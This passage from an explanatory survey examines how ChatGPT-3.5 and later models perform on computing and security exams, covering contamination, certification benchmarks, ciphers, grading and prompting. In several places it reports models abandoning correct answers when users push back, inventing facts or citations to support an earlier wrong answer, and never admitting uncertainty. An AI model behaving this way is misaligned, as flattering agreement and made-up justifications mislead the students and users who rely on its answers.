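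Solutions to practice problems are especially likely to be in the training data, since people publish them in blogs, videos and code collections. A famous problem may appear there many times. *Beyond the Textbook* acknowledges that the models may have trained on solutions to the CodingBat tasks, and the same is plausible for the Blind 75.

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3.5's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains a given problem. They can instead compare the model's accuracy on problems written before and after the training cutoff, the date at which the data end. The model cannot have memorized problems written after the cutoff, so if its accuracy drops sharply on them, some of its correct answers to earlier problems probably came from memorization.

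Newer problems may simply be harder, so a good test also needs a measure of difficulty, such as the share of people who solve each problem. If m is the model's accuracy and h is the human success rate, the unexplained drop is

(m_old − m_new) − (h_old − h_new)

Suppose a model solves 60% of old problems and 30% of new ones, while the human success rate falls from 55% to 45%. The model's accuracy drops by 30 points. Difficulty explains about 10 of those points, and contamination may explain the other 20. This assumes that harder problems affect the model and people equally, which is doubtful. A sudden drop at the cutoff is therefore better evidence of contamination than a gradual decline over several years.

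The comparison can also underestimate contamination. A newly published problem may be an old one with a different story, and the model may have seen the original. Later updates to a chatbot can also add newer material, so researchers need to know the training cutoff of the exact version they tested.

Joshi and colleagues did not sort their LeetCode problems by date, so their results cannot show how much of the 92.9% came from memory. Either contamination or easier problems could explain why scores were high on CodingBat and the Blind 75 but only about half on the first LeetCode set and the Python projects.

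ChatGPT often got questions wrong even when their solutions were online. Joshi and colleagues took all their model solutions from the same public sources as the questions, yet ChatGPT's accuracy on the database exams was only about a third. If memory did help on the Blind 75, it was probably because those problems appear online far more often than an old exam paper does.

Testing a chatbot can contaminate later tests, because its developer may use the conversations for training. Some of the Delft professors let Segers enter only publicly available course material into ChatGPT, because they did not want their answers used to train it.

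## Cybersecurity questions

ChatGPT-3.5 performed very differently in two studies of security and networking courses. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT and Students*, Denaro, Ducange and colleagues (2025) compared it with students on two network and computer security courses at an online university. They describe its performance as very good in both, on multiple-choice and open questions. In the other study, at Krefeld, it scored 51.9% on the data network management exam, which covers how to design, run and secure large networks, and passed by less than two points.

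Question format is unlikely to explain the difference, since ChatGPT did well on both formats in the online courses. Question content probably matters more. An open question can ask for a widely published definition, or describe a new network and ask how to protect it. Denaro and colleagues gave ChatGPT no course material or extra training, so general knowledge of security must have been enough for most of their questions. At Krefeld, Krüger and Gref found that ChatGPT had particular trouble applying firewall rules and routing protocols to networks made up for the exam. The two studies also used different exams and markers, which may account for part of the gap.

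Denaro and colleagues found a few invented answers, which occurred when several questions had the same or a very similar context. Such questions differ only in details, so a general answer can easily fail to address the specific question.

### A network made up for the exam

In an invented example, a college gives its staff network addresses that begin with 10.0.1 and its students addresses that begin with 10.0.2. A firewall, which decides what traffic may pass, has two rules for the server that holds the exam records:

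1. Allow every address that begins with 10.0.
2. Block every address that begins with 10.0.2.

Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches. A student at 10.0.2.7 matches rule 1, so the firewall lets the student in and never gets to rule 2. Swapping the two rules fixes this.

Routers, which pass traffic from one network to the next, use the most specific matching route, regardless of the order in which routes are listed. If a router has one route for addresses that begin with 10.0 and another for those that begin with 10.0.2, it uses the second for 10.0.2.7. A candidate can describe both principles correctly and still lose the marks by mixing them up, or by forgetting that the students' addresses also begin with 10.0.

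Web search doesn't help much with such a question. BingAI, which could search, scored 47.1% on the network management exam and failed. Krüger and Gref noted that it often struggled when it could not find a solution directly online. GPT-4 didn't fully solve the harder tasks but scored 65.4%, because its partial solutions were often correct and its mistakes were less serious.

### Common facts and specialist details

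In *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and models from 2025 on the same security questions. They collected questions for four professional certificates from practice websites, checked the answers by hand and added two existing question sets. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one.

| Question set | Subject | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
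|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric80 | General security | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| MMLU Computer Security | General security | 80.0% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Fortinet ICS/SCADA | Concepts in industrial security | 81.4% | 88.4% | 86.0% | 76.7% |
| Cisco | Networking and its security | 67.0% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | A formal standard for industrial security | 66.0% | 69.8% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
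| Fortinet NSE | One manufacturer's security products | 51.8% | 53.2% | 61.7% | 62.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was already close to the newer models on general security. The largest improvement came on the Cisco questions, where GPT-5 got 37 more right out of 200. It got only two more right of the 141 Fortinet NSE questions, and two more of the 53 on the industrial standard. Keppler and colleagues think this is because the web contains plenty of text about general concepts but relatively little about formal standards and proprietary products.

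The benchmark for human experts is 80% because that is a typical pass mark for such certificates. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached it on three of the six sets. No model reached it on Fortinet NSE, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on the industrial standard, with 81.1%. It answered four more questions correctly than the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet, too small a difference to show that the older model is more accurate on questions about the standard.

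A good score on some sets required little specialist knowledge. Keppler and colleagues called a question easy if at least two of three small models answered it correctly. They classed 67% of the ICS/SCADA questions as easy, compared with 55% for Cisco, 45% for the industrial standard and 39% for Fortinet NSE. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on these four sets follow the same order.

The researchers also had GPT-5 describe what made questions hard. According to GPT-5, easy questions need a single fact, such as a standard port number, while hard ones need a manufacturer's exact commands, the wording of a standard or several steps of troubleshooting. This fits the Krefeld results, but it is weak evidence. When GPT-5 used the best set of descriptions to sort new questions into easy, medium and hard, its average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 39%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

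Low scores on Fortinet NSE may also have more than one cause. Knowing a product's default setting requires recalling a single, sometimes obscure, fact, while troubleshooting a described network requires applying several facts together. Many of the hardest questions required both and had several correct options, so one mistake lost the whole mark.

The questions come from practice websites and may be unrepresentative, since users tend to share the ones they find difficult or surprising. The websites also publish answers, which may have been in the models' training data. If so, this did not help much with questions on Fortinet products. The scores are for models from 2025, and students can now use newer ones.

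*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight other security benchmarks and classified six as testing only knowledge, one as testing only practical skills and one as testing both. None tested whether a model could use security tools. The paper's own benchmark adds such questions. It has 30,000 multiple-choice questions, divided evenly between knowledge, skills and tools, and 240 open questions.

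### Applying an access rule

The Bell-LaPadula model, a standard topic in security courses, shows how a short rule can be easy to recite and awkward to apply. It protects secrets by giving every user a clearance and every document a classification on the same scale. Users may not read documents above their level ("no read up") or write to documents below it ("no write down"). With L(u) for the user's level and L(d) for the document's,

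- the user may read the document only if L(u) ≥ L(d)
- the user may write to the document only if L(u) ≤ L(d)

Suppose a company has three levels, from Public through Confidential to Secret, and Ana has Confidential clearance.

| Document | Level | May Ana read it? | May Ana write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen menu | Public | Yes | No |
| Staff budget | Confidential | Yes | Yes |
| Merger plan | Secret | No | Yes |

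The right-hand column looks wrong to most people at first. Ana can't edit the canteen menu, yet she can add a note to a merger plan she isn't allowed to see. If she could write to the menu, she could copy the staff budget into it, and everyone could read it there. Adding to the merger plan reveals nothing to people with a lower clearance. (Real systems often restrict this further, because someone who can't read a document can still damage it.)

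A candidate who relies on the everyday idea that a higher clearance brings more rights will answer that Ana can edit the menu. Another likely mistake is to confuse the model with the Biba model, which protects data from corruption instead of disclosure and reverses both rules. The two models usually appear in the same textbook chapter, and their descriptions use nearly the same words.

Exam questions can make the comparison harder by adding categories. A user may read a document only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the document's level and covers all its categories. A user may write to a document only if its level is at least as high as the user's and its categories include all of the user's. Suppose Ben has Secret clearance for Finance, and a document is Confidential and in the Personnel category. Ben may not read it because his clearance does not cover Personnel, although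 comparing only the levels would allow it. He may not write to it either, because its level is below his.

None of this takes much working memory, since each answer needs only one or two comparisons. The difficulty is getting their direction right. ChatGPT-3.5 got the direction wrong on the Tübingen exam when it confused a lower bound on a function's growth with an upper bound.

### Copying answers and checking them

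The distinction between recall and application also affects how much a student can gain from ChatGPT. A student who copies and pastes submits its answers unchanged, without the knowledge to check them. A student who knows some of the subject can interpret each answer before deciding what to submit. The student can also use ChatGPT as an assistant, asking it for definitions or intermediate steps and applying them to the question.

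Negative marking makes these differences larger. Suppose ChatGPT gets 14 of 20 multiple-choice questions right, and an informed student recognizes four of the six mistakes. The table shows the marks with deductions of zero, one-third and one full mark per wrong answer.

| What the student does | No deduction | ⅓ off | 1 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies all 20 answers | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Leaves the four mistakes blank | 14 | 13.3 | 12 |
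| Corrects the four mistakes | 18 | 17.3 | 16 |

If each wrong answer loses a full mark, a student who copies all of ChatGPT-3.5's answers scores 40%. Correcting four of the wrong answers raises the score to 80%. Leaving those four blank instead raises it to 60%, and the student can do this without knowing the right answers.

Deciding what to leave blank requires some judgement. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and a wrong one costs *d* marks, submitting it is worth p − (1 − p)d marks on average. This is positive when

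p > d / (1 + d)

If a wrong answer loses a third of a mark, submitting an answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above 25%. The threshold rises to 50% if a wrong answer loses a full mark, so an answer with a 40% chance of being right is worth submitting under the first rule but not the second. Students who copy from ChatGPT without knowing the subject can't estimate that chance, and its answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

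ChatGPT's wrong answers sometimes contain the information needed to correct them. For example, it gave Joshi and colleagues a correct explanation but the wrong option. A student would lose the mark by copying that option, but could find the right one by understanding the explanation.

Checking can also do harm if the student is wrong, because ChatGPT could abandon a correct answer when challenged, as it did with Segers. If a wrong answer loses a full mark, replacing a right answer with a wrong one lowers the score by two marks, so two such mistakes would cancel the gain from correcting two of ChatGPT's errors.

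### Why some ciphers are easier than others

Introductory security courses often include shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. If A is 0, B is 1 and so on up to Z, which is 25, a shift of *k* turns letter *x* into

y = (x + k) mod 26

and decoding reverses it with x = (y − k) mod 26. Here are two encodings of the word "stay".

| Letter | Number | Shift of 13 | Shift of 2 |
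|---|---|---|---|
| s | 18 | 31 mod 26 = 5, f | 20, u |
| t | 19 | 32 mod 26 = 6, g | 21, v |
| a | 0 | 13, n | 2, c |
| y | 24 | 37 mod 26 = 11, l | 26 mod 26 = 0, a |

The results are "fgnl" and "uvca". A person who can decode one can decode the other, and the smaller shift is easier to count.

GPT-3.5 performed very differently on the two shifts. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested it on 100 ordinary English sentences encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts. Each prompt stated the shift and included an example. The model decoded 21% of the sentences with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift. GPT-4 decoded 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

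The shifts that worked, 1, 3 and 13, are the ones people write about most. A shift of 1 is the obvious way to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues found that these three were the most common in a large collection of web text, where a shift of 13 appeared about 60 times as often as a shift of 2.

Their results also suggest that GPT-3.5 did not apply the rule even with a shift of 13. Because 13 is half of the alphabet's 26 letters, encoding and decoding are the same operation, so a system that followed the rule should do equally well at both. GPT-3.5 decoded about a fifth of the sentences correctly but encoded almost none. The main difference is that decoding produces ordinary English, which a language model is good at predicting, while encoding produces strings such as "fgnl".

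With a shift of 8, GPT-4 wrongly decoded "But this time, there may also be another reason" as "Say what you, think and then be silent". The output is a different sentence in mostly fluent English, whereas a few errors in counting letters would have produced misspelled words.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of a decoded sentence *s*, given the encoded text *c*, is proportional to

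P(c | s) × P(s)

The first factor measures how well the sentence fits the encoded text, and the second how common such a sentence is. For someone who decodes perfectly, the first factor is zero for every sentence except the right one, so the second has no effect. If the model is unsure about the decoding, several sentences remain possible and the more common one has an advantage. For example, if the right word fits twice as well as a wrong one, but the wrong word is ten times as common, the wrong word is five times as likely. McCoy and colleagues expect the models' errors to follow this pattern, but do not assume that the models literally calculate it.

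They tested the prediction by making the sentences less natural. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences encoded with a shift of 13, but only 13% when the answer was a random-looking series of unlikely words. In a less extreme case, it changed the unusual name "Annathon" to "Annabeth".

The models might also make errors because they process text as tokens rather than individual letters. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 correctly spelled 99.8% of 1,000 words, so it had information about individual letters. But those were real words that each formed a single token, so the model could still have problems with encoded text.

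*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that prompting strong models to decode shift ciphers one letter at a time improved their results, although they remained far from perfect. The reasoning model o1-preview also did better. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did better with the more common shift of 13 when the sentence was less likely. Its accuracy ranged from 92% on the most likely sentences to 47% on the least likely.

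Other classical ciphers remained difficult for models in 2025. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that even advanced models scored 45.14 on decryption tasks that human codebreakers can solve. A student can check a proposed solution to a shift cipher by re-encoding it and comparing the result with the original ciphertext, which takes a minute or two for a short sentence.

### Practical exercises

Security courses also set practical exercises, where students must find a flaw or recover a hidden message. In *Evaluating the Impact of ChatGPT on Exercises of a Software Security Course* (2023), GPT-4 identified 20 of the 28 flaws that the researchers had inserted into a program. The researchers judged its ability to find and fix the flaws satisfactory, with room for improvement.

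Reasoning models completed many harder exercises by 2025. *AICrypto* (2025) used 150 cryptography challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants prove they have solved a problem by recovering hidden text. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 84, and OpenAI's o3 completed 81 at its high setting and 74 at its standard setting.

The researchers also checked whether published solutions might have helped the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 40 of the 85 challenges with official solutions online (47%) and 44 of the 65 without (68%). Both versions of o3 also did better on the challenges without published solutions. If the models had relied mainly on memorized solutions, they should have done better on the challenges with published solutions, unless those challenges were much harder.

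## Detailed written answers and explanations

ChatGPT-3.5's longer answers were usually fluent, relevant and at least partly right. They lost marks in three main ways. Some were correct but too general, which is a particular risk in security exams where similar questions differ only in details. Some left out points the question required. In others, the explanation contradicted the final answer.

### A correct answer worth four marks out of ten

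An operating systems exam might ask what the system does when a program reads from a page that is not in memory and memory is full. An invented answer in a general style would be: "A page fault occurs and the operating system takes over. It chooses a page to remove, loads the missing page from disk and lets the program continue." Every statement is true, but the answer earns less than half marks under an invented marking scheme.

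| Required point | Available | Earned |
|---|---|---|
| The processor raises a page fault and passes control to the operating system | 2 | 2 |
| The system checks that the program may use the address | 1 | 0 |
| It chooses a page to remove | 1 | 1 |
| The choice follows a rule, such as "least recently used" | 1 | 0 |
| If the removed page has changed, the system first saves it to disk | 2 | 0 |
| It loads the missing page from disk | 1 | 1 |
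| It updates the page table, which records where each page is | 1 | 0 |
| It restarts the instruction that failed | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **4** |

The answer loses the last mark because "lets the program continue" is too general. The program has to repeat the instruction that failed, but the phrase could also mean going on to the next one. Leaving out the step that saves a changed page is a more serious error, because a system built from this answer would lose data.

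Four marks out of ten is a pass if the pass mark is 40% but a fail if it is 50%. The same answer would have earned full marks on a two-mark question that gave one mark for the page fault and one for loading the page.

### Rating correctness and completeness separately

Faculty members at Delft University of Technology complained about missing detail far more often than about errors. Schulze Balhorn, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT's answering capabilities in natural science and engineering*, asked 900 of them for three questions each: one that should be easy for a Bachelor's student, one at Master's level and one open research question. The 198 who took part supplied 594 questions. ChatGPT answered each question once, in a new conversation, using releases from December 2022 to February 2023. The faculty members then rated the answers to their own questions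 from 1 to 5 on nine criteria.

| Level of question | Scientific correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 3.76 | 3.51 |
| Master's | 3.35 | 2.93 |
| Open research | 3.43 | 2.85 |

A correctness rating of 4 meant "mostly correct", and a completeness rating of 3 meant complete but without enough detail. Completeness fell by 0.66 points from the Bachelor's questions to the research questions, while correctness fell by only 0.33. ChatGPT's answers therefore seem to have lost more detail than accuracy as the questions got harder, although a point may not mean the same on both scales.

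Of the 355 written comments, 91 criticized a lack of detail or depth, and 28 called an answer incorrect. One participant described an answer as "mostly narrative and generic". Eleven said that on research questions ChatGPT listed established facts from the literature without interpreting them.

Of the skills rated, ChatGPT did best on relevance, with 4.46 for the Bachelor's questions, and averaged 4.17 for its English. It did worst on critical attitude (2.11), which measured whether it questioned its own results. That score is hard to interpret because about half of the participants thought the criterion did not apply to their questions. But ChatGPT never replied that it did not know, even though the participants rated 37 answers completely incorrect.

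The participants knew that ChatGPT had written the answers, and they had no student answers for comparison. They came from five faculties, and 36 of them worked in the one that includes computer science. Ratings did not differ significantly between faculties, so the lack of detail probably affected computing answers too.

Govender (2024), in *My AI students*, also rated completeness separately from accuracy, but on a school exam. ChatGPT, Google Bard and Microsoft Bing answered 42 questions from South Africa's final-year exam in information technology. Govender says only that ChatGPT ran on GPT-3 at the time, which probably means the free version. ChatGPT earned 81% of the marks, Bing 92% and Bard 68%.

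Govender reports that 76.2% of the 126 answers were incomplete, but this is probably a labelling mistake. On the scale used, 1 means incomplete, 2 adequate and 3 comprehensive. With the published counts of 96 incomplete, 28 adequate and 2 comprehensive answers, the mean would be

(96 × 1 + 28 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 126 = 1.25

The published mean is 2.75, which results from swapping the first and last counts:

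(2 × 1 + 28 × 2 + 96 × 3) / 126 = 2.75

The marks support the second version. The chatbots earned full marks on 102 of the 126 answers, which would be very unlikely if 96 had significant parts missing, so about three quarters of the answers were probably comprehensive. This is weak evidence about long answers, however, because 38 of the 42 questions carried only one or two marks. On the only six-mark question, the published totals imply that Bing earned three marks and ChatGPT and Bard earned none.

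Overall scores can hide missing detail. *The AI Companion in Education* (He, Aliasgari and colleagues, 2024) examines answers that fell short on difficult computing questions written by the researchers, so its examples do not show how common such failures were. The researchers say they used GPT-3.5, but some tasks involved uploading files, so a later version may have produced some of the answers.

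One task was to design a database system for facial recognition. ChatGPT gave a broad overview without detailed guidance or code. The researchers rated it 5 for correctness, clarity and coherence but 1, the lowest rating, for usefulness and completeness. With their weights, the score was

0.4 × 5 (correctness) + 0.2 × 1 (usefulness) + 0.2 × 5 (clarity) + 0.1 × 5 (coherence) + 0.1 × 1 (completeness) = 3.8

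That is 76% of the maximum of 5, for an answer that they considered almost useless.

### Whole scripts at the Open University

*Bob or Bot* (Richards, Waugh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether answers like these would pass under normal marking. The study used end-of-module assessments from four computing modules at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. Each marker received five ChatGPT scripts and ten student scripts without knowing which were which. There were 90 scripts in all, so 30 came from ChatGPT.

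| ChatGPT's scripts | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory undergraduate module | 40% | All above 85%, a distinction |
| Other undergraduate modules | 40% | All passed |
| Taught postgraduate module | 50% | None passed |

The higher pass mark may explain some of the postgraduate failures, since a script with 45% would have passed at undergraduate level, but it cannot explain the fall from over 85% in the introductory module to under 50% in the postgraduate one. Harder questions are a likely cause, since the Delft ratings also fell from Bachelor's to Master's level.

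ChatGPT scored below 40% on questions about personal development planning and reflection, according to a summary by He and colleagues. These questions ask students about their own experience, which ChatGPT would have to invent or describe in general terms.

In a second Open University study, from 2024, 43 markers graded 944 scripts from many subjects. The plan, described in the Open University's *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments*, was to mix student answers with answers from GPT-4. NCFE, the education charity and awarding body that funded the study, reports in *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University* that the AI answers passed on 58 of 59 questions. Marks fell as the level of study rose.

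The AI answers failed only one question, which asked for an activity plan. Students had to apply specific module material, and the markers had unambiguous guidance. In the invented page-fault example, markers using a vaguer scheme might have accepted "lets the program continue" for the last mark. One failed question is not enough to tell whether the task or the marking guidance contributed more to the failure.

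FE Week's *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments study finds* reports that superficial answers and answers that strayed from the question were also common in weaker students' work. A marker who gives such students a low pass will probably give ChatGPT one too.

Essays also need references to real publications. Hunt and Di Miceli (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of 3 Large Language Models in Higher Education*, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. ChatGPT probably invented four of the ten references it supplied for essays on computer science education in April 2024, and two of 13 in February 2026. The three chatbots' marks for these essays rose between the two tests, but the markers still found fault with the content. The samples were small, as each chatbot wrote only six essays in each year across the two subjects tested.

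### Written answers and multiple choice

In the data of Joshi and colleagues, ChatGPT did better on written questions (58.3%) than on single choice and multiple select (41.3%), which seems to conflict with the complaints about missing detail. Partial credit does not explain this result, because both figures count only fully correct answers. It would explain a similar result in studies that count marks, where a general answer can earn four marks out of ten but a wrong option usually earns nothing.

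The results by subject help more.

| Subject | Short and long answers | Single choice and multiple select |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | 27 of 32 (84%) | None set |
| Machine learning | 30 of 38 (79%) | 16 of 52 (31%) |
| Data structures and algorithms | 15 of 28 (54%) | None set |
| Databases | 16 of 53 (30%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |

ChatGPT did much better on written questions than on the other format in machine learning, where both formats came from the same Berkeley exams, but no better in databases. Its written scores in the two subjects differ by 49 points (95% interval about 31 to 67), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without databases, its accuracy on written questions would be 73%.

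The Delft study found no such gap between faculties, but a faculty-wide average can hide large differences between courses. Joshi and colleagues blame much of the variation on missing context in the prompts, though they did not test this on the database questions.

One machine learning question shows how a written answer can be complete without being long. A bag holds five balls, of which θ are blue and the rest red. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets blue, red, blue and blue. The question asks for the likelihood of this sequence as a function of θ. The chance of blue is θ/5 on each draw, so the answer is

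(θ/5) × (1 − θ/5) × (θ/5) × (θ/5)

ChatGPT answered this question correctly and explained its answer clearly. The question required no arithmetic, and a complete answer needed few details.

Multiple-select questions are harder to score well on than written ones, because a single wrong judgement loses the whole mark. A model that judges each of four statements correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would earn the mark in only 41% of cases (0.8⁴). It would average 80% on a written question that gave one mark for each judgement. This could explain part of the gap in machine learning, where the exams included multiple-select questions.

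### Right explanation, wrong option

Most of the wrong multiple-select answers that Joshi and colleagues collected came after a correct explanation. Sometimes ChatGPT misread an option, as it may have done in the tree traversal question, or treated an option as containing text that did not appear in the question.

After working out an answer, the model still has to match it to the right letter. Suppose a question asks which of these algorithms keep equal items in their original order: (A) merge sort, (B) heapsort, (C) insertion sort and (D) quicksort. A model could correctly explain that merge sort and insertion sort do, then write "A and B" instead of "A and C". A student who understood the explanation would rarely make this mistake except through carelessness.

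ChatGPT can also give a correct answer and then contradict it in the explanation. He et al. asked it to find every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to zero, and it wrote correct code. When they asked about the running time, it first gave the right answer but then reasoned its way to a wrong one. A marker could reasonably give such an answer some credit or none, depending on whether the marking scheme rewards the first answer or the conclusion.

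### Answering first and explaining afterwards

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) examines how a wrong first answer affects the explanation after it, using yes-or-no questions such as whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered "Yes" or "No" in the first token more than 95% of the time. Many of these answers were wrong, and the models then justified them with false explanations.

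Suppose flights run from A to B, B to C and D to E, and the question is whether someone can fly from A to E. The correct answer is no, because no flight connects C to D. A model that begins with "Yes" may then invent a flight from C to D to support its answer.

The researchers also showed the models their false explanations without the answers that had led to them, and the models could often identify these explanations as incorrect. In the example, a model might invent the flight from C to D to support its "Yes", yet reject it when asked about that flight alone. The researchers therefore suggest that the false statements came from what they call snowballing, in which a model stays consistent with its earlier mistake, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

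Even when the prompt asked for the reasoning first, with the instruction "Let's think step by step", snowballing occurred in 95% of the cases the model got wrong. This percentage excludes questions the model got right, so it does not show whether the instruction reduced the total number of errors.

Snowballing makes a written justification weak evidence of how ChatGPT reached its answer. Reasons written after the verdict cannot have contributed to it. Putting them first lets them influence the verdict, but the multiple-select errors show that the verdict may still not follow from them.

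### Giving up a correct answer

Joshi and colleagues found that when they contradicted a response, ChatGPT immediately apologized, agreed with them and changed its answer to a wrong one. This is probably because people often apologize in ordinary writing when someone points out a mistake, and a language model can continue the conversation that way without checking who is right.

ChatGPT could also correct itself when a user raised a valid objection. In one exercise, He and colleagues told it that it had confused two registers (small storage locations in a processor), and it corrected the error after several attempts. But it could agree with the user even when the user was wrong, so its agreement did not show that an objection was valid.

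For a student who challenges every answer, the effect on the score depends on how often ChatGPT gives up a right answer. Let *a* be its accuracy before the challenge, *g* the chance that it gives up a right answer and *f* the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Its accuracy after the challenge is

a(1 − g) + (1 − a)f

In Segers's results, *a* is 61% on the multiple-choice exams in object-oriented programming, and *f* is 52% on second attempts at all his multiple-choice questions. With these values, challenging every answer raises the score only if *g* is below about one third. If ChatGPT gave up half of its right answers, its accuracy would fall from 61% to 51%. Neither Segers nor Joshi and colleagues measured *g*.

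## How later methods and models reduced the errors

Students using ChatGPT-3.5 gained little from rewording the prompt, but they could remove the numerical errors by asking for a program and running it. Most of the later improvement came from replacing the model, first with GPT-4 and then with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### Rewording the prompt

For *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), Borges, Foroutan and colleagues collected 5,579 questions from exams, assignments and exercise sessions in 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. Of these, 3,460 were multiple-choice and 2,119 were open. The researchers discarded about 57% of the material they first gathered, including every question that depended on a diagram, so their scores cover only text questions.

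The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the questions using eight prompting strategies, all simple enough for a student to copy. The GPT-3.5 scores below are averages of the published results for the computer science courses, with each course weighted equally.

| Strategy | What the model had to do | Open questions (10 courses) | Multiple choice (11 courses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Answer directly | 58.2% | 43.1% |
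| One-shot | Answer after seeing a similar question with its solution | 58.7% | 45.0% |
| Expert | Answer in the role of three experts, with the answers then combined | 60.5% | 43.7% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Reason step by step, then answer | 60.1% | 45.1% |
| Four-shot chain-of-thought | The same, after four worked examples | 60.3% | 50.0% |
| Tree-of-thought | Imagine three experts who criticize each other's steps | 50.5% | 39.5% |
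| Self-reflect | Check its own step-by-step answer and revise it | 59.5% | 43.4% |
| Metacognitive | Interpret the question, propose an answer, reassess it and confirm | 57.2% | 46.4% |
| **Majority** | | **57.2%** | **53.4%** |
| **Max** | | **83.2%** | **82.8%** |

These figures are shares of credit, so they include partly correct answers. On multiple-choice questions with several right options, answers could earn partial credit, and wrong selections were not penalized. For open questions, GPT-4 compared each answer with the official solution and graded it correct (1), mostly correct (0.66), mostly incorrect (0.33) or incorrect (0).

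Teaching staff from 11 courses regraded a sample of the open answers. Their average grade for GPT-3.5's step-by-step answers was 57.7%, close to the 60.2% average from GPT-4's grading. But staff and GPT-4 gave the same grade to only 36% of these answers, and in software engineering the staff average was 47.9%, compared with 72.9% from GPT-4. The open-question scores are therefore rough, and some are probably too high.

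Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5's score by only two points on each kind of question. Giving it four worked examples helped more on multiple choice, and using an imaginary panel of experts lowered its score. All the strategies were tested on the same questions, so this is a much fairer test of prompting than the one that used the role prompt on the two LeetCode sets.

The same instruction to reason first helped GPT-4 far more, raising its average on the 11 multiple-choice courses from 47.3% to 70.1%. GPT-4 was only four points ahead of GPT-3.5 when both answered directly, so most of its lead came from the reasoning it wrote down. Writing out the steps seems to help only when most of them are right, and GPT-3.5 made too many mistakes to gain much from it.

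Self-reflection prompts the model to check whether its reasoning was accurate. This is milder than the challenge that made ChatGPT abandon correct answers, because it does not claim that the reasoning was wrong. GPT-3.5 scored slightly lower after self-reflection than with its unrevised step-by-step answers, but GPT-4's score on open computer science questions rose from 73.0% to 76.6%.

The "majority" method combines the eight results for each question. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the model's most frequent answer, which a student could do without knowing the subject. This raised GPT-3.5's score to 53.4%, higher than with any single prompt, because the model's wrong answers varied more between prompts than its right ones did. For open questions, the method takes the most frequent grade, which students could not do because they do not see the grades.

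The "max" score is the best of the eight results. Suppose that of the eight answers to an open question, two are graded correct, two mostly correct and four mostly incorrect. The majority score is 0.33, the max score is 1 and the average is 0.58.

A max score of over 80% depends on someone picking out the best answer. Luck can also produce a high max score on multiple-choice questions. With four options and one right answer, eight independent random guesses include the right one 1 − (3/4)⁸ = 90% of the time, which is higher than GPT-3.5's score. The max score on open questions is more informative because guessing seldom works there, but taking the best of eight grades from an inconsistent grader inflates it too.

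### Running a program

In Madrid, Udías and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 the same 69 probability questions again, with an extra instruction to write code in R, a programming language for statistics. They asked each question ten times, ran the programs and compared the results with the correct numbers. The programs were right all ten times on 31 questions, some of the time on others, and never on 12 questions according to the paper's text, or 13 according to its table of results.

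Arithmetic mistakes disappeared because ChatGPT no longer did the arithmetic. For the question about drawing eight shoes from ten pairs, a suitable program needs one line:

`1 - choose(10, 8) * 2^8 / choose(20, 8)`

Here `choose(10, 8)` is the number of ways to choose eight pairs out of ten. The computer returns 0.909, the correct answer. If the model leaves out the factor `2^8`, the computer returns 0.9996. The computer carries out whatever method the program contains, so it corrects numerical errors but not reasoning errors.

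Most of the remaining mistakes were conceptual. ChatGPT had particular trouble with conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened, when the question did not present it straightforwardly. It could identify the type of problem and describe the operations but still get the operations wrong. The researchers took the questions it had consistently failed and repeated them in both Spanish and English. They found no difference, so poor Spanish was not the cause.

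Code occasionally got around a reasoning error. In one part of exercise 10, the lecturers had found faulty reasoning in the written answer, but all ten programs gave the right number. Some programs simulated thousands of repetitions instead of using formulas. For the shoes, such a program could list the numbers 1 to 10 twice, draw eight entries at random and check whether any number appears twice. After repeating this 100,000 times, its result will usually be within 0.002 of the exact answer. The model then only has to describe the experiment correctly, which can be easier than counting the combinations.

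Despite this, Udías and colleagues found no clear overall advantage in marks for the programs.

| Exercise | Written answer | Programs | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.67 | 10.0 | Numerical errors in all three parts disappeared |
| 13 | 5.31 | 10.0 | Numerical errors in all three parts disappeared |
| 8 | 10.0 | 6.7 | The programs never solved the third part |
| 16 | 4.04 | 1.5 | An error in the first part spoiled the later ones |

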